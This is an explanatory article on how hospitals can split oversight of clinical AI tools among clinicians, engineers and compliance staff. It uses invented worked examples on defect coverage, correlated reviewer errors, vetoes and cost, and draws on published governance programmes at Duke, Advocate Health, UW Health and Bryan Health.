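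One difficulty is that clinicians may not know enough to catch an algorithm's errors. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, which summarises the article, Price cites an algorithm that learned to detect pneumonia from X-rays. It did well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the first hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A doctor at another hospital could hardly discover this from one patient's X-ray. Price expects medical schools to teach more about AI but doubts that this will remove automation bias, especially when clinicians are under pressure.

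Time and workload make this worse. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day, and a tool that drafts notes saves five minutes of typing for each. Checking a draft properly takes three minutes, so the real saving is 40 minutes a day. If the clinic has already booked more patients because it expected to save 100 minutes, the doctor will probably skimp on the checking. Price points out that care is most rushed in poorly funded settings. Those settings are also the least able to test a tool before use, so their rushed clinicians have the most errors to catch.

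A clinician who spots a possible AI error may still find it hard to act. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. Accepting the tool's output could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and, if the tool turns out to be right, facing liability for a delayed diagnosis. Agreeing with the tool is often easier and safer for the doctor, even when disagreeing would be better for the patient.

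Many places have no suitable clinician. Price told Michigan Law that a tool meant to do an ophthalmologist's work loses its value if an ophthalmologist has to double-check every answer. Patients with no ophthalmologist nearby would benefit most from such a tool.

These arguments show that the treating clinician needs help, but not who should give it. Price himself draws a different conclusion from the one used to support three-role oversight.

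### Knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen proposed four conditions for effective human oversight in a commentary from a collaboration between Duke Health and Erasmus MC, a Dutch academic hospital. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises them as knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and the practical ability to intervene. The original terms, given in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026), are epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness.

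A person can have authority over an AI tool's output without being able to intervene effectively. Suppose an AI tool reorders a radiologist's list and wrongly places a patient with a brain bleed near the bottom. The radiologist has full authority to disagree with that ranking, but she doesn't open the scan until three hours later, when disagreeing can't recover the lost time. She could intervene effectively only if the hospital limited how long any scan may wait, or if somebody regularly looked through the low-priority scans.

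The four conditions explicitly include protected time and a working off switch, though a hospital could argue that the support it will owe overseers under the EU's AI Act covers both. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* also requires that the clinician be able to carry on safely when the system is unavailable. Doctors will hesitate to switch off a tool if doing so would halt the clinic.

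Dividing the checks can cover tasks that no single person could handle. The gastroenterology review points out that an endoscopist working alone cannot inspect the training data, modify updates or detect drift. It therefore proposes that developers define the intended use and validate updates, hospitals evaluate and monitor the tool locally, and clinicians interpret the output for their patients.

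But a hospital can have all four capacities among its staff and still have no effective oversight. An engineer might know that the lactate values feeding a sepsis alert have jumped. A nurse might have time to reassess the patients, and the medical director might have the authority to suspend the alert. None of this helps if the engineer's message goes to a mailbox that neither the nurse nor the director reads.

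Atiku and colleagues compare each checking task with the person assigned to it. They use the term "oversight asymmetry" for cases where that person must verify an output but lacks the information, time or authority to do so. A reviewer without final authority can still do the job if there is an effective way to escalate problems. This is a useful test for a three-role arrangement because the hospital can apply it to one named person and one task before the tool goes live. The idea still needs testing in practice, since it comes from an analysis of 64 Reddit threads, most of them about ordinary hospital discharge without AI. The four conditions are likewise an argument from people who work on AI governance, supported more by common sense than by trial data.

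### Price's alternative

For now, Price would have regulators and hospitals give clinicians narrow, clearly defined tasks, with training and ongoing monitoring. He does not recommend three-role oversight as the long-term answer, and eventually wants some medical AI to work without constant clinician oversight. Developers would test these tools with minimal help from clinicians, and the FDA and bodies such as the Coalition for Health AI would evaluate them as independent products. After release, experts would check random samples of the tools' work.

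Dividing the checks has some appeal because many tools seem to assume an expert doctor with plenty of time, who is rarely available. In an earlier comment, *Health AI, System Performance, and Physicians in the Loop*, Price (2024) warns that a system designed around such an expert may fail when that expert is absent. A more cautious designer would build a tool that performs acceptably whoever is using it. Price also notes that people want different things from the human in the loop. Patients may want someone to protect their dignity or put their interests first, while physicians may want to keep control. A nurse who explains an AI result kindly can help patients even if she can't detect errors, as long as nobody counts her presence as a safety check.

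Spot checks need large samples if serious errors are rare. If one output in 100 contains a serious error, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Auditors also need clinical knowledge to recognise an error such as a missed diagnosis, and someone with access to the logs has to find out why it happened. Price's proposal would therefore remove clinicians from most individual decisions but still leave clinicians and engineers plenty of oversight work elsewhere.

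The main disagreement is over how much of this work can be done centrally. Price's own pneumonia example suggests that tools behave differently in different places. If they behaved the same everywhere, one good evaluation could replace thousands of local committees, and small hospitals would gain the most. But a national evaluator could not know that one hospital's laboratory plans to change its units in March. Central testing with audits may be enough for a stable task with standard equipment, such as screening retinal photographs from an approved camera. It is much less likely to be enough for a sepsis alert that depends on dozens of local data feeds.

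### An invented example of coverage

A simple calculation shows why different reviewers might find more than one reviewer working harder. Suppose a new tool has 40 defects, ten of each kind:

- Clinical defects, such as an alert that fires after the doctor has already ordered antibiotics.
- Technical defects, such as software that treats a missing blood result as normal.
- Compliance defects, such as a licence that covers adults only, on a ward that also admits teenagers.
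- Combined defects, which people usually recognise only by putting their knowledge together, such as the earlier change of lactate units.

Each reviewer finds 80% of the defects in their own field and 10% of every other kind, including the combined kind. A clinician working alone therefore finds 8 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 11 of the 40 defects.

Now suppose a clinician, an engineer and a compliance officer review the tool separately, and whether one of them misses a defect does not affect whether the others do. All three miss a given clinical defect with probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162, so they find 83.8% of the clinical defects, or about 8.4. They find the same number of technical defects and of compliance defects. All three miss a given combined defect with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so they find only about 2.7 of those. In total, they find about 28 defects.

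Suppose the reviewers then meet and find 60% of the combined defects that their separate reviews missed. That adds about 4.4 defects and brings the total to about 32.

| Expected number of defects found | Clinical (10) | Technical (10) | Compliance (10) | Combined (10) | All (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Three clinicians, separately | 9.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 18 |
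| Clinician, engineer and compliance officer, separately | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 28 |
| The same three, plus a joint session | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 32 |

Three clinicians find 18 defects with the same number of reviews as a mixed team, so most of the gain comes from the mix of knowledge rather than the extra people. Most of the gain also comes before anybody meets. A hospital that collected three good written reports without holding a meeting would do much better than one that relied on a single clinician, though it would miss most of the combined defects.

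The percentages are invented, and the result depends on them. If a tool had no combined defects, a joint session would add nothing. Nobody knows what share of real defects are combined. The table also counts all defects equally, although one dosing error can matter more than ten missing signatures.

### When reviewers make the same mistake

The calculation assumes that reviewers miss problems independently. But they often read the same vendor presentation, use the same test data and hear from the same enthusiastic colleague, so they may well miss the same problems.

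Take two reviewers who each miss 20% of defects. If their misses are independent, both overlook a defect 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is the miss rate of each reviewer. With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12. The pair misses 12% of defects, three times as many as before, although neither reviewer has become any worse.

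Out of 100 defects, the first reviewer misses 20. An independent colleague would catch 16 of those, leaving 4% of the defects undetected, but a colleague who tends to miss the same defects as the first reviewer would catch only eight, leaving 12%. A hospital that sees two signatures on a form may think 4% go undetected when the figure is 12%. The form looks the same in both cases, so someone would have to compare what each reviewer missed to tell the difference.

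Dividing the checks among professions should help because they look at different evidence, but reviewers with different jobs are not necessarily independent. If the engineer tests the tool only on the vendor's data, the compliance officer quotes the engineer's report, and the clinician relies on both, all three will miss an error in the data. It would be better for the engineer to test the tool on the hospital's own records and for the clinician to read a sample of cases without seeing the tool's answer.

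Meetings can also lead reviewers to make the same errors. In the invented example, the joint session found about four more defects. That gain would disappear if a confident speaker in the session persuaded the others to drop about one in six of the 28 defects already found. Asking each reviewer to submit written findings before the meeting is a precaution that takes little effort, and it leaves a record of concerns that the group later dismissed.

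The three professions may also share a blind spot. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that oversight that relies on a single, supposedly neutral reviewer misses harms to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once. Adding two more professionals may not fix this. If a tool works poorly for older women who speak little English, the committee may have no member with a reason to look for the problem. This is an argument for including patients' representatives, whom the three-role scheme leaves out.

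### Five places where work changes hands

Dividing the work creates handoffs, and their number can grow faster than the number of people involved. Three people form three pairs who may need to talk, and five people form ten. Other handoffs exist however the hospital organises itself, because the vendor, the regulator and the wards are separate. At any handoff, the hospital can lose information that somebody needs, or leave a duty undone because each side thought it belonged to the other.

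| Handoff | Information that can go missing | Duty that can lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor to hospital | Whom the vendor tested the tool on, and how it performed in each group | Checking whether the hospital's patients are similar |
| Testing to live use | The staffing and workflow during the test | Responding to the output and watching results after the project team leaves |
| Update to retesting | What changed, and when | Deciding how much testing to repeat |
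| Incident report to technical repair | The software version, the inputs, and what the clinician saw | Finding the cause and confirming that a repair worked |
| Legal approval to changed use | The limits of the approved use | Asking for a new review |

Hospitals often learn too little from a vendor to judge whether a tool suits their patients. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) cites a study of all 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Fewer than a third came with performance results by sex, and fewer than a quarter with results by age. A compliance officer can confirm that such a device has clearance, but a children's hospital cannot learn from the clearance whether anyone tried the device on children. Somebody has to ask the vendor, and it is easiest to insist on an answer before signing the contract.

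Alerts can lose human follow-up when a system moves from testing to live use. During a trial, a project nurse may call the ward about every alert. After launch, the alert appears on a busy screen and nobody calls. According to Price, most problems with AI devices in the FDA's incident reports were technical, but problems with human use or workflow were four times as likely to harm a patient. An engineer's test of the software would miss these problems because they arise from how people respond to the software.

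A tool can also overload the next service even when it works as intended. *From model failure to system harm* gives the example of a threshold that finds more cases but produces more referrals than specialists can handle, so everybody waits longer. The paper recommends that hospitals agree before launch on how they will respond if this happens, such as by raising the threshold, adding capacity or returning to the old system. The go-live meeting is a good time to write this down, because the people who understand the test are still present.

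Updates are harder because they may arrive without any event that prompts a review, as with the FDA's change plans. Without such a plan, a US manufacturer typically files a new application to show that the new version is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Price points out that small changes can add up, so version C may not be equivalent to version A even if B is equivalent to A and C to B. A hospital that tested version A may eventually be running something quite different, even though a regulator accepted every step.

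With language models, the hospital itself can cause the change. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of accountability for these models, notes that organisations alter a model's prompts and the documents it draws its answers from. If a pharmacist replaces an old antibiotic guideline among those documents, the tool's advice may change overnight, although the vendor has released nothing and the compliance officer has no new contract to read. The pharmacist may not think of this as changing the AI.

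Incident reports should give engineers information from the ward, but in the American national system they can convey very little. A study that Price cites found that 98% of reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023 concerned five devices, and that most described the error only as a "malfunction". An engineer can do little with that description unless someone has also recorded the software version and the patient's data at the time. Across all medical devices, manufacturers submit almost 97% of reports, and nearly a third arrive late, mostly by more than six months. Individual clinicians have no direct legal duty to report to the FDA, and hospitals need not report malfunctions that have caused no death or serious injury.

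Poor performance may never become an incident. If a score is a little worse for one group of patients, no single case looks like an accident, so nobody files a report. This is an argument for regular joint reviews, since waiting for reports will miss such problems.

Legal approval covers a particular use, but staff often change the use for sensible reasons. Price gives the example of a tool that helps clinicians assess skin lesions. Under a suitable change plan, the manufacturer could validate it for additional smartphone cameras that meet the plan's specifications, but would need a new submission to sell a version for patients to use themselves. A hospital might come close to offering that version by letting patients send in photographs and giving them the result before a doctor has looked. The manufacturer would not have applied for anything, so no regulator would have had a chance to object.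 In his 2024 comment, Price welcomes some uses beyond a tool's approved label if they bring care to people who would otherwise have none. He may be right about some of them, but a hospital should be aware that it is making that choice.

A better form can fix missing information, but it would not help with the pharmacist's guideline or the patients' photographs, because nobody thought there was anything to report. For cases like these, a named owner has to ask on a fixed schedule what has changed, and ward staff need a short list of changes that require a call.

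### Diffused responsibility

When several people contribute to a harmful outcome, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and dividing oversight among three roles seems likely to create it. The clinician might truthfully say that engineering approved the data, the engineer that the clinicians chose the threshold, and the compliance officer that the paperwork was complete. Chaturvedi and colleagues find that organisations using language models routinely have no named person who answers for the system, no record of how it produced a given output, and no set process for correction.

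One reply is to have the three groups give their opinions and make one person, perhaps the chief medical officer, decide and answer for the decision. The hospital then knows whom to call at night when the tool malfunctions. But if this person has little real control, naming them only settles who gets blamed. Atiku and colleagues relate this to the moral crumple zone, in which blame for a system's failure falls on a human operator who had limited control over it. Moving responsibility from an overworked doctor to an overworked chief medical officer would do little to fix this problem.

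In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) describe a debate among researchers over whether to divide responsibilities clearly among the people involved or have them share responsibilities. They favor joint accountability because decisions made with AI depend on several people, and because they think it would encourage collaboration and avoid scapegoating. Explanations of how a model reached its output can help these people exchange information, but Bagave and colleagues do not expect explanations to solve the problem alone. The framework is a conceptual proposal, without evidence that it changes what people do.

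Joint accountability can be combined with a named decision-maker. The engineer can answer for the claim that the software rejects a lactate result without a unit, and the clinician for the claim that nurses know what to do when that happens. The decision-maker answers for the decision to use the tool based on both claims. If the software turns out to accept such results, the decision-maker should share the blame with the engineer, because it was also a mistake to approve a sepsis alert without asking for the software's test results.

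Bagave and colleagues also cite an argument that people can fairly be held accountable for a decision only if they have control over it and are aware of its consequences. By this argument, the decision-maker needs to be able to stop the tool and to receive the three reports in a form that a non-specialist can understand. A chief medical officer who gets a 90-page technical file an hour before the meeting has little awareness or control.

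### Rubber stamps and independent challenge

Committees can rubber-stamp as easily as individuals. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* warns that a nominal human checkpoint may satisfy procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence largely unchanged, and *Beyond Automation* makes much the same point about placing a human signature at the end of an algorithmic pathway. Adding signatures may not fix this, and a third may even make matters worse by persuading ward staff that someone else has looked carefully.

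To prevent empty reviews, *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes that hospitals specify who conducts each review, when, with what information and what power to reverse a decision, and how they record it. That makes an empty review easier to notice, though a reviewer could still complete every field without doing a real review. A hospital could also test its review committee by occasionally giving it a tool with a known defect and seeing whether anyone objects.

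American banks offer a useful comparison because they have long used models to decide whom to lend to and how much risk to take. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators on 17 April as SR 26-2, replaced the main guidance, a 2011 letter called SR 11-7. The new guidance keeps a principle called effective challenge, in which objective experts critically analyse a model and bring about changes where needed. These experts need to know enough to understand the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

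Expertise, independence and standing would all help on a hospital's committee. The surgeon who persuaded the hospital to buy a tool has expertise and standing but little independence. A junior data scientist may have expertise and independence but too little standing, so people may ignore her if she objects to the surgeon's favourite project. An outside consultant can supply expertise and independence, but may soften the report in the hope of another contract. The bank regulators also warn about conflicts of interest between the people who develop models and those who validate them. In a hospital that builds its own tools, the same engineer may do both jobs.

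The guidance also covers several of the handoffs described above. It advises banks to validate products they buy, even when the vendor withholds code or data, and to consider further analysis before extending a model to a new use. Banks should also look at risk across models that share assumptions, data or methods. A hospital that buys five tools reading the same laboratory feed should do this too, since one change of units could affect all five.

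However, the comparison only partly supports three-role oversight. The Federal Reserve states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review and not on how the bank organises its risk management. On this view, a hospital could do well with all its reviewers in one department, and dividing them into three would not guarantee good results. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other regulators, confirms that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI or agents, so a hospital will need another model for overseeing AI that writes notes or carries out tasks. The regulators said in April that they planned to ask for comments on banks' use of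 generative AI and agents.

### Delay, vetoes and cost

Review takes time, and delaying a good tool can harm patients, just as using a bad one can. In the hypothetical hospital described earlier, early treatment prompted by the sepsis alert prevented 90 cases of sepsis a year, so each month of review would mean seven or eight more cases. Reviewers may find this harm easy to ignore because nobody writes an incident report about a patient an unapproved tool would have helped.

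Doing the reviews at the same time would avoid some of the delay. If the clinical review takes three weeks, the technical review four and the compliance review six, the total falls from 13 weeks to six. The saving shrinks if one reviewer's demands force another to start again, for example when a privacy change removes a variable that the model needs. The three reviewers can prevent some of this by talking early on. The bank guidance also allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent, provided that users know the model's limitations and the bank restricts its use or monitors it more closely. A hospital could similarly use an unvalidated sepsis alert on one ward with extra staff, although this would put patients at risk rather than money.

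Whether to give each reviewer a veto is a harder choice. Suppose each of the three reviewers wrongly objects to 10% of sound tools, and their mistakes are independent. If any one of them can block a tool, the hospital will reject 27% of sound tools. Deciding by majority reduces this to about 3%, but it also lets two reviewers overrule the one with the relevant expertise. Suppose a tool has one serious technical defect, which the engineer has an 80% chance of finding and the other two each have a 10% chance of finding. With vetoes, the hospital stops the tool 84% of the time. With a majority vote, it does so only 15% of the time, because the other two usually miss the defect and outvote the engineer.

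It makes little sense to count votes among people the hospital chose for their different knowledge. A named decision-maker who has to answer each objection in writing can ask the engineer for evidence, see whether a restriction would solve the problem, and overrule a weak objection. This works less well for legal objections, since no chief medical officer can authorise something unlawful. But much legal advice is about uncertain risks, so a compliance officer should distinguish between "this is illegal" and "a regulator might ask questions". For a tool already in use, there is a good case for letting any of the three groups suspend it at once and letting the named decision-maker decide whether to restart it. A mistaken pause is usually easier to undo than an injury, provided the ward can work safely without the tool.

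In many hospitals, the deciding objection will probably be the staff time required. Suppose each review in the coverage example takes 40 hours. Adding the engineer and the compliance officer takes another 80 hours and finds 17 more defects, at about five hours each. A four-hour meeting of all three takes 12 staff hours and finds about four more, at about three hours each. On these invented figures, both are worth the time for a tool that affects thousands of patients, but a poor use of staff for one that suggests meeting times.

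Oversight also continues after approval. Price reports that insurers rarely reimburse hospitals for the systems needed for continuous performance monitoring, so poorer hospitals may be unable to do this monitoring and richer ones may see little reason to. A small hospital might have one IT manager, a part-time compliance officer and no data scientist. If it had to set up three expert reviews, it might use no AI, or the same two people might sign off on all three.

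Such a hospital could get some of the expertise from outside. Bank regulators accept outside validation as long as the bank oversees it. In his interview with Michigan Law, Price calls for academic medical centres, policymakers and non-governmental organisations to develop standards and best practices together and distribute them widely. A group of rural hospitals could share an engineer who tests each tool once on their pooled data. Each hospital would still need someone on site to tell the engineer when the laboratory plans to change its units.

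## How health systems have organised the work

Several health systems have published accounts of how they review clinical AI. In most, a small team is responsible for each tool and a committee oversees all the tools. Clinicians and technical staff tend to run the small team. Compliance staff more often join at the committee level or supply questions for a form that others fill in, so oversight is not quite divided among all three roles.

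In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) give the most detailed recent description of who does what. Two of them work at Duke University's health policy institute and the third in Duke Health's AI governance programme. They drew on a workshop in September 2025 and on calls with health systems and policy specialists. They found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI, so their scheme is a proposal built from practices that people described to them. They report no test of the scheme as a whole.

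The scheme separates the people who want a tool from those who judge it. The deployment team includes the clinical and technical owners described earlier, here called the business owner, who knows the clinical work the tool will affect, and the technology owner, who knows the tool. If the hospital built the tool, one of its developers usually becomes the technology owner. For bought tools, some health systems appoint a member of the IT staff. A governance team reviews the deployment team's work, and the two teams should have no members in common "if possible", which it often won't be in a hospital with one data scientist.

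### A sepsis alert from request to withdrawal

No single programme publishes every step in equal detail, so the process below combines the Duke scheme with two programmes in use. *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (2025) describes the procedure at Advocate Health, a large system in the American Southeast and Midwest. Wells, Nguyen and colleagues developed it from a literature review, interviews with staff, developers and patients, and a design workshop. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes the committee at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. Where these schemes let the hospital decide who does a task, the table gives the most natural assignment.

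| Step | Who prepares the evidence | Who decides | What passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Clinical owner | Data science team, on whether the tool needs review | Intake form |
| Risk tier | Clinical owner and data scientist | The same two, with other experts as needed | Screening answers and proposed tier |
| Technical and clinical testing | Deployment team | Governance team | Test results and risk management plan |
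| Legal review | Clinical owner and vendor | Legal and compliance staff | Findings and conditions of use |
| Silent deployment | Technical owner, with clinicians who review cases | Governance team | Results on live data |
| Approval | Governance team | Governance committee | Summary of the review and monitoring plan |
| Monitoring | Both owners | Governance team | Attestations and incident reports |
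| Update | Vendor and technical owner | Governance team, on whether to repeat the review | Revised plan and new version number |
| Pause | Whoever monitors the tool | The person named in the plan | Notice to staff and the substitute workflow |
| Withdrawal | Both owners | Governance committee | Updated inventory of tools |

If the head of an emergency department at Advocate wanted the invented sepsis alert, she would fill in a form stating the problem, the intended use, the expected benefits, the evidence, any FDA approval, and the risks, including the worst case. The worst case might be that nurses stop screening patients themselves and miss those the alert does not flag. Writing this down is useful before anyone has worked on the tool for months.

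Advocate's review process excludes simple scores that a user can check, research in which patients have consented to the use of AI, and physical devices with AI inside, because the FDA already regulates those devices. Excluding devices saves work, but an ultrasound machine with built-in AI could reach the wards without the local scrutiny that a separate program would get. At UW Health, Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their committee may not know about AI that a vendor has embedded in a broader product and does not market as an algorithm. Joyce and colleagues recommend an inventory of tools, but it would cover these products only if somebody recognised them as AI.

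The next step is to set the risk tier. A data scientist at Advocate goes through ten screening questions, and one worrying answer is enough to require a longer review. The sepsis alert goes straight to that review because it supports diagnosis. The longer review covers, among other things, whether the evidence from elsewhere is strong enough, or the other setting similar enough, for the hospital to skip local validation. An alert that depends on local laboratory feeds does need local validation, so it is classed as high-risk and, like every high-risk tool, goes to the committee.

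One high-risk answer in the longer review is enough to rate a tool high-risk. Wells and colleagues decided against a composite score because averaging can hide a serious risk. A tool that scored 1 out of 5 on nine kinds of risk and 5 out of 5 on the tenth would average only 1.4.

The tier also depends on the workflow around the tool. A tool that could do significant harm is high-risk, but one whose potential harm is more than minor but not significant can count as moderate risk if the workflow controls that harm, for example because a nurse checks every alert. Considering the workflow is reasonable in principle, but at this stage the nurse's checks are only planned. Joyce and colleagues warn that automation bias can weaken such checks, so a hospital that lowered a tool's tier because of human review should reassess the tier once the tool is live.

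Under the Duke scheme, the deployment team documents each known risk with its severity and likelihood, proposes a way to reduce it, and tests the tool locally, ideally in the intended workflow. UW Health requires validation on its own live data and a clinician's review of whether the model predicts the right thing. It also counts practical burdens, such as the number of alarms and how many patients staff must work up to find one case. The governance team decides which questions each tool raises, and can ask for more information or a different plan. It would be wise for the governance team to choose some of the test cases too, since otherwise the people who want the tool are the ones testing it.

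Legal review varies most between programmes. At Advocate, legal questions are part of the general form. The clinical owner has to produce the FDA letter, and a tool that seems to need FDA approval but lacks it is classed as high-risk. Security and financial reviews may follow the AI review, so a security flaw could send a tool back after everyone else has finished. Bryan Health, another American system, has a separate legal and compliance group with its own 12-question assessment.

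Duke's earlier programme, Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, made silent deployment a distinct phase. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* outlines the programme's four phases and their checkpoints. *DEPLOYR* describes how Stanford ran several models silently in the live record system, where clicks on buttons in the record triggered each prediction. Running a model in real time can expose a problem that testing on old records would miss. For example, the record of a past admission contains every lactate result, but during the admission a result may arrive an hour after the sepsis model runs.

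The committee at Advocate can allow a high-risk tool under high-risk conditions, send it to a pilot or research study, or refuse it. The second option is useful when a tool is promising but has weak evidence. If the tool goes ahead, the clinical owner and the data scientists write a plan for monitoring it. High-risk tools also carry a label for users with the tool's purpose and the review's findings, and users receive regular training.

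### After the tool goes live

The clinical owner at Advocate must regularly attest that the tool is still used as approved, the data and workflow have not substantially changed, the tool delivers the expected benefit, no unforeseen risk has appeared, and no new regulation raises concerns. This takes little effort and gives one person a reason to ask about each point. But the head of the emergency department might sign in good faith the week after the laboratory changed its lactate units, because she has no way of seeing the change. The attestation would be more reliable if a technical owner signed the statement about data and a compliance officer signed the one about regulation.

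UW Health relies less on one person. The sub-committee that tested a tool keeps meeting after launch, as often as suits the tool, and tracks its performance over the years. The people who know what happened during testing are therefore still involved when something changes.

Duke Health has added an AI flag to its ordinary form for reporting patient safety events. When someone ticks it, a clinical reviewer and a central monitor from the AI governance programme join the usual investigation, along with the tool's clinical owner and model owner. The clinical reviewer records how severe the event was, what caused it and what would prevent another. The owners then carry out the remedy, and severe cases go to the programme's leaders. A separate repository collects complaints about problems that are not safety events, such as poor usability. Dashboards show leaders how often problems occur by tool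 and location.

This is one of the better published designs for getting information from a ward to an engineer. Reporting takes little effort, and the investigation draws on both clinical and technical knowledge. However, somebody has to suspect the AI first. Joyce and colleagues note that staff don't always know a tool is part of their workflow. Patients know even less. Some health systems therefore have governance staff or an AI specialist look at every safety report that might involve AI. For the sepsis alert, a hospital could also compare every case of late treatment with the alert's log, whether or not anyone had ticked a box. With 240 missed patients a year, that would mean checking about five cases a week.

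Under the Duke scheme, hospitals ask vendors to point out version changes that may affect safety. A change in the tool or in the risk plan may prompt a new review. When an owner leaves or moves to another job, the hospital must appoint a new one.

Pausing a tool takes the most preparation, because staff won't have time to devise another workflow on the day. Joyce and colleagues want the deployment team to set safety thresholds before launch and plan how staff will work without the tool. A hospital might decide that if sepsis alerts fall by 25% from one week to the next, the technical owner calls the clinical owner, who can switch the alert off and have nurses return to their old screening form. That threshold would have caught the hypothetical change of units, which cut alerts by a third.

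Tools can also become unnecessary. UW Health used a model to predict busy days in one emergency department so that managers could call in another doctor. As patient numbers grew, the hospital raised its regular staffing and no longer needed the extra shift or the model. Liao and colleagues count this as a successful retirement, as distinct from removing a tool because it performed badly.

### What the programmes report about their results

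Duke's earlier programme oversaw 52 models at the time of its publication, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*. By 2022, UW Health had overseen two retirements and ten deployments across nine applications, and had rejected one tool before clinical use because it performed poorly. Advocate has classed about half of the tools it reviewed as low-risk, but Wells and colleagues do not report the number of tools.

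They do not report review times or the number of refusals either, and Liao and colleagues do not say how long their reviews took. These accounts therefore don't show whether the process delays good tools by a week or a year. The number of refusals alone would also be hard to interpret. A committee that refuses almost nothing may be approving proposals without scrutiny, or its requirements may be so clear that people don't submit weak ones. Advocate's experience suggests that weak evidence is common, since many tools needed more research or a pilot first. It would help to know what happened to those tools.

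The organisations behind all three programmes had the money and expertise to build them. People involved in the UW Health and Advocate programmes wrote the accounts of them, and neither account includes a comparison group or a measure of how much harm the process prevented. Such harm is difficult to measure because the model that UW Health kept out of use might have injured patients, or clinicians might have ignored it. A system with many hospitals could learn more by introducing its review process at a few of them at a time and comparing late diagnoses, unnecessary treatment and time to approval.

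Many frameworks have been published, but they are no substitute for such evidence. A review of frameworks for acute care, *Governance for safe and responsible AI in healthcare organisations*, found 77. Only 15 of them included an oversight mechanism such as an AI committee, and only 10 covered all four components the reviewers looked for. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* found 19 frameworks among 10,175 records, about half from authors based in North America. According to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, an earlier review of 25 implementation frameworks found that 84% covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after deployment, when patients are exposed to the tool.

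### One committee or several panels

UW Health began with a separate workgroup for each tool. The groups were flexible and brought together clinicians, data scientists, IT staff and ethicists, but nobody had an overview of all the tools or could ensure that every group applied the same standards. UW Health then created one committee that receives every request and sets common principles. For each tool, the committee commissions a sub-committee with the relevant expertise. The committee itself includes a law professor with expertise in ethics and staff from the diversity office.

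Bryan Health divides the work among five groups, which cover clinical matters, IT and security, law and compliance, quality, and data analytics. Each group has its own 12 questions. A central workgroup of the groups' leaders first decides whether a tool needs all five reviews, then combines the findings into one risk profile for the people who will implement the tool. This is the closest published match to oversight by clinicians, engineers and compliance staff, though it adds quality and data analytics. Joyce and colleagues describe it only briefly, and at the time Bryan Health was still working out its criteria for monitoring tools after launch.

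Bryan Health's specialists each answer their own questions, which helps keep their reviews independent. However, a defect that spans specialties, such as the change of lactate units, can be missed unless the central workgroup notices it. A UW Health sub-committee should be more likely to catch such a defect because its technical staff and clinicians meet with each other. A hospital could combine the two approaches by collecting written findings first and then having a mixed group meet about each high-risk tool.

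A third possibility is to divide the work by phase. *Advancing healthcare AI governance* cites proposals for an executive committee with subpanels, such as a group with IT expertise that leads monitoring. This puts experts where the hospital needs them most, but it adds a handoff between testing and live use. The people monitoring a tool might not know why the testers chose its threshold.

The maturity model in that paper, the Healthcare AI Governance Readiness Assessment (HAIRA), is meant to help hospitals choose a level of governance that suits their resources. It has five levels, from improvised arrangements to leading programmes, and benchmarks in seven areas, including organisational structure, validation and monitoring. The researchers derived it from published recommendations. They mention 35 frameworks in the abstract but describe 29 articles in the results. They do not report in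 the abstract that any hospital has tried HAIRA. A hospital at a higher level follows more of the published recommendations, but its patients may not be safer as a result.

*From principles to practice*, published in *BMJ Digital Health and AI* on 24 September 2026, also adapts the structure to the organisation. The framework's developers used a scoping review, documents and interviews, then held workshops and applied their checklist to example tools. According to the preprint, this showed that the checklist was usable and could identify risks. That is more testing than HAIRA's abstract describes, but far less than a study that followed hospitals using the framework for several years.

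The preprint's supplement, *AI healthcare governance framework*, describes three arrangements:

- A digitally mature hospital sets up a separate AI committee, with an advisory group of experts and an operations group for daily work.
- A hospital with developing capacity gives the job to an existing committee, such as the one for quality and safety, and appoints leads for the clinical, technical, legal and other parts of the checklist.
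- A hospital with limited capacity spreads the checks over existing departments and has one coordinator keep track of them.

A separate AI committee need not be permanent. As staff gain experience, a hospital can move the committee's work back into its ordinary bodies for clinical governance, privacy and security. The most and least advanced hospitals could therefore have similar organisation charts, although their staff would have very different skills. This suggests that having an AI committee is a poor measure of how well a hospital oversees its AI tools.

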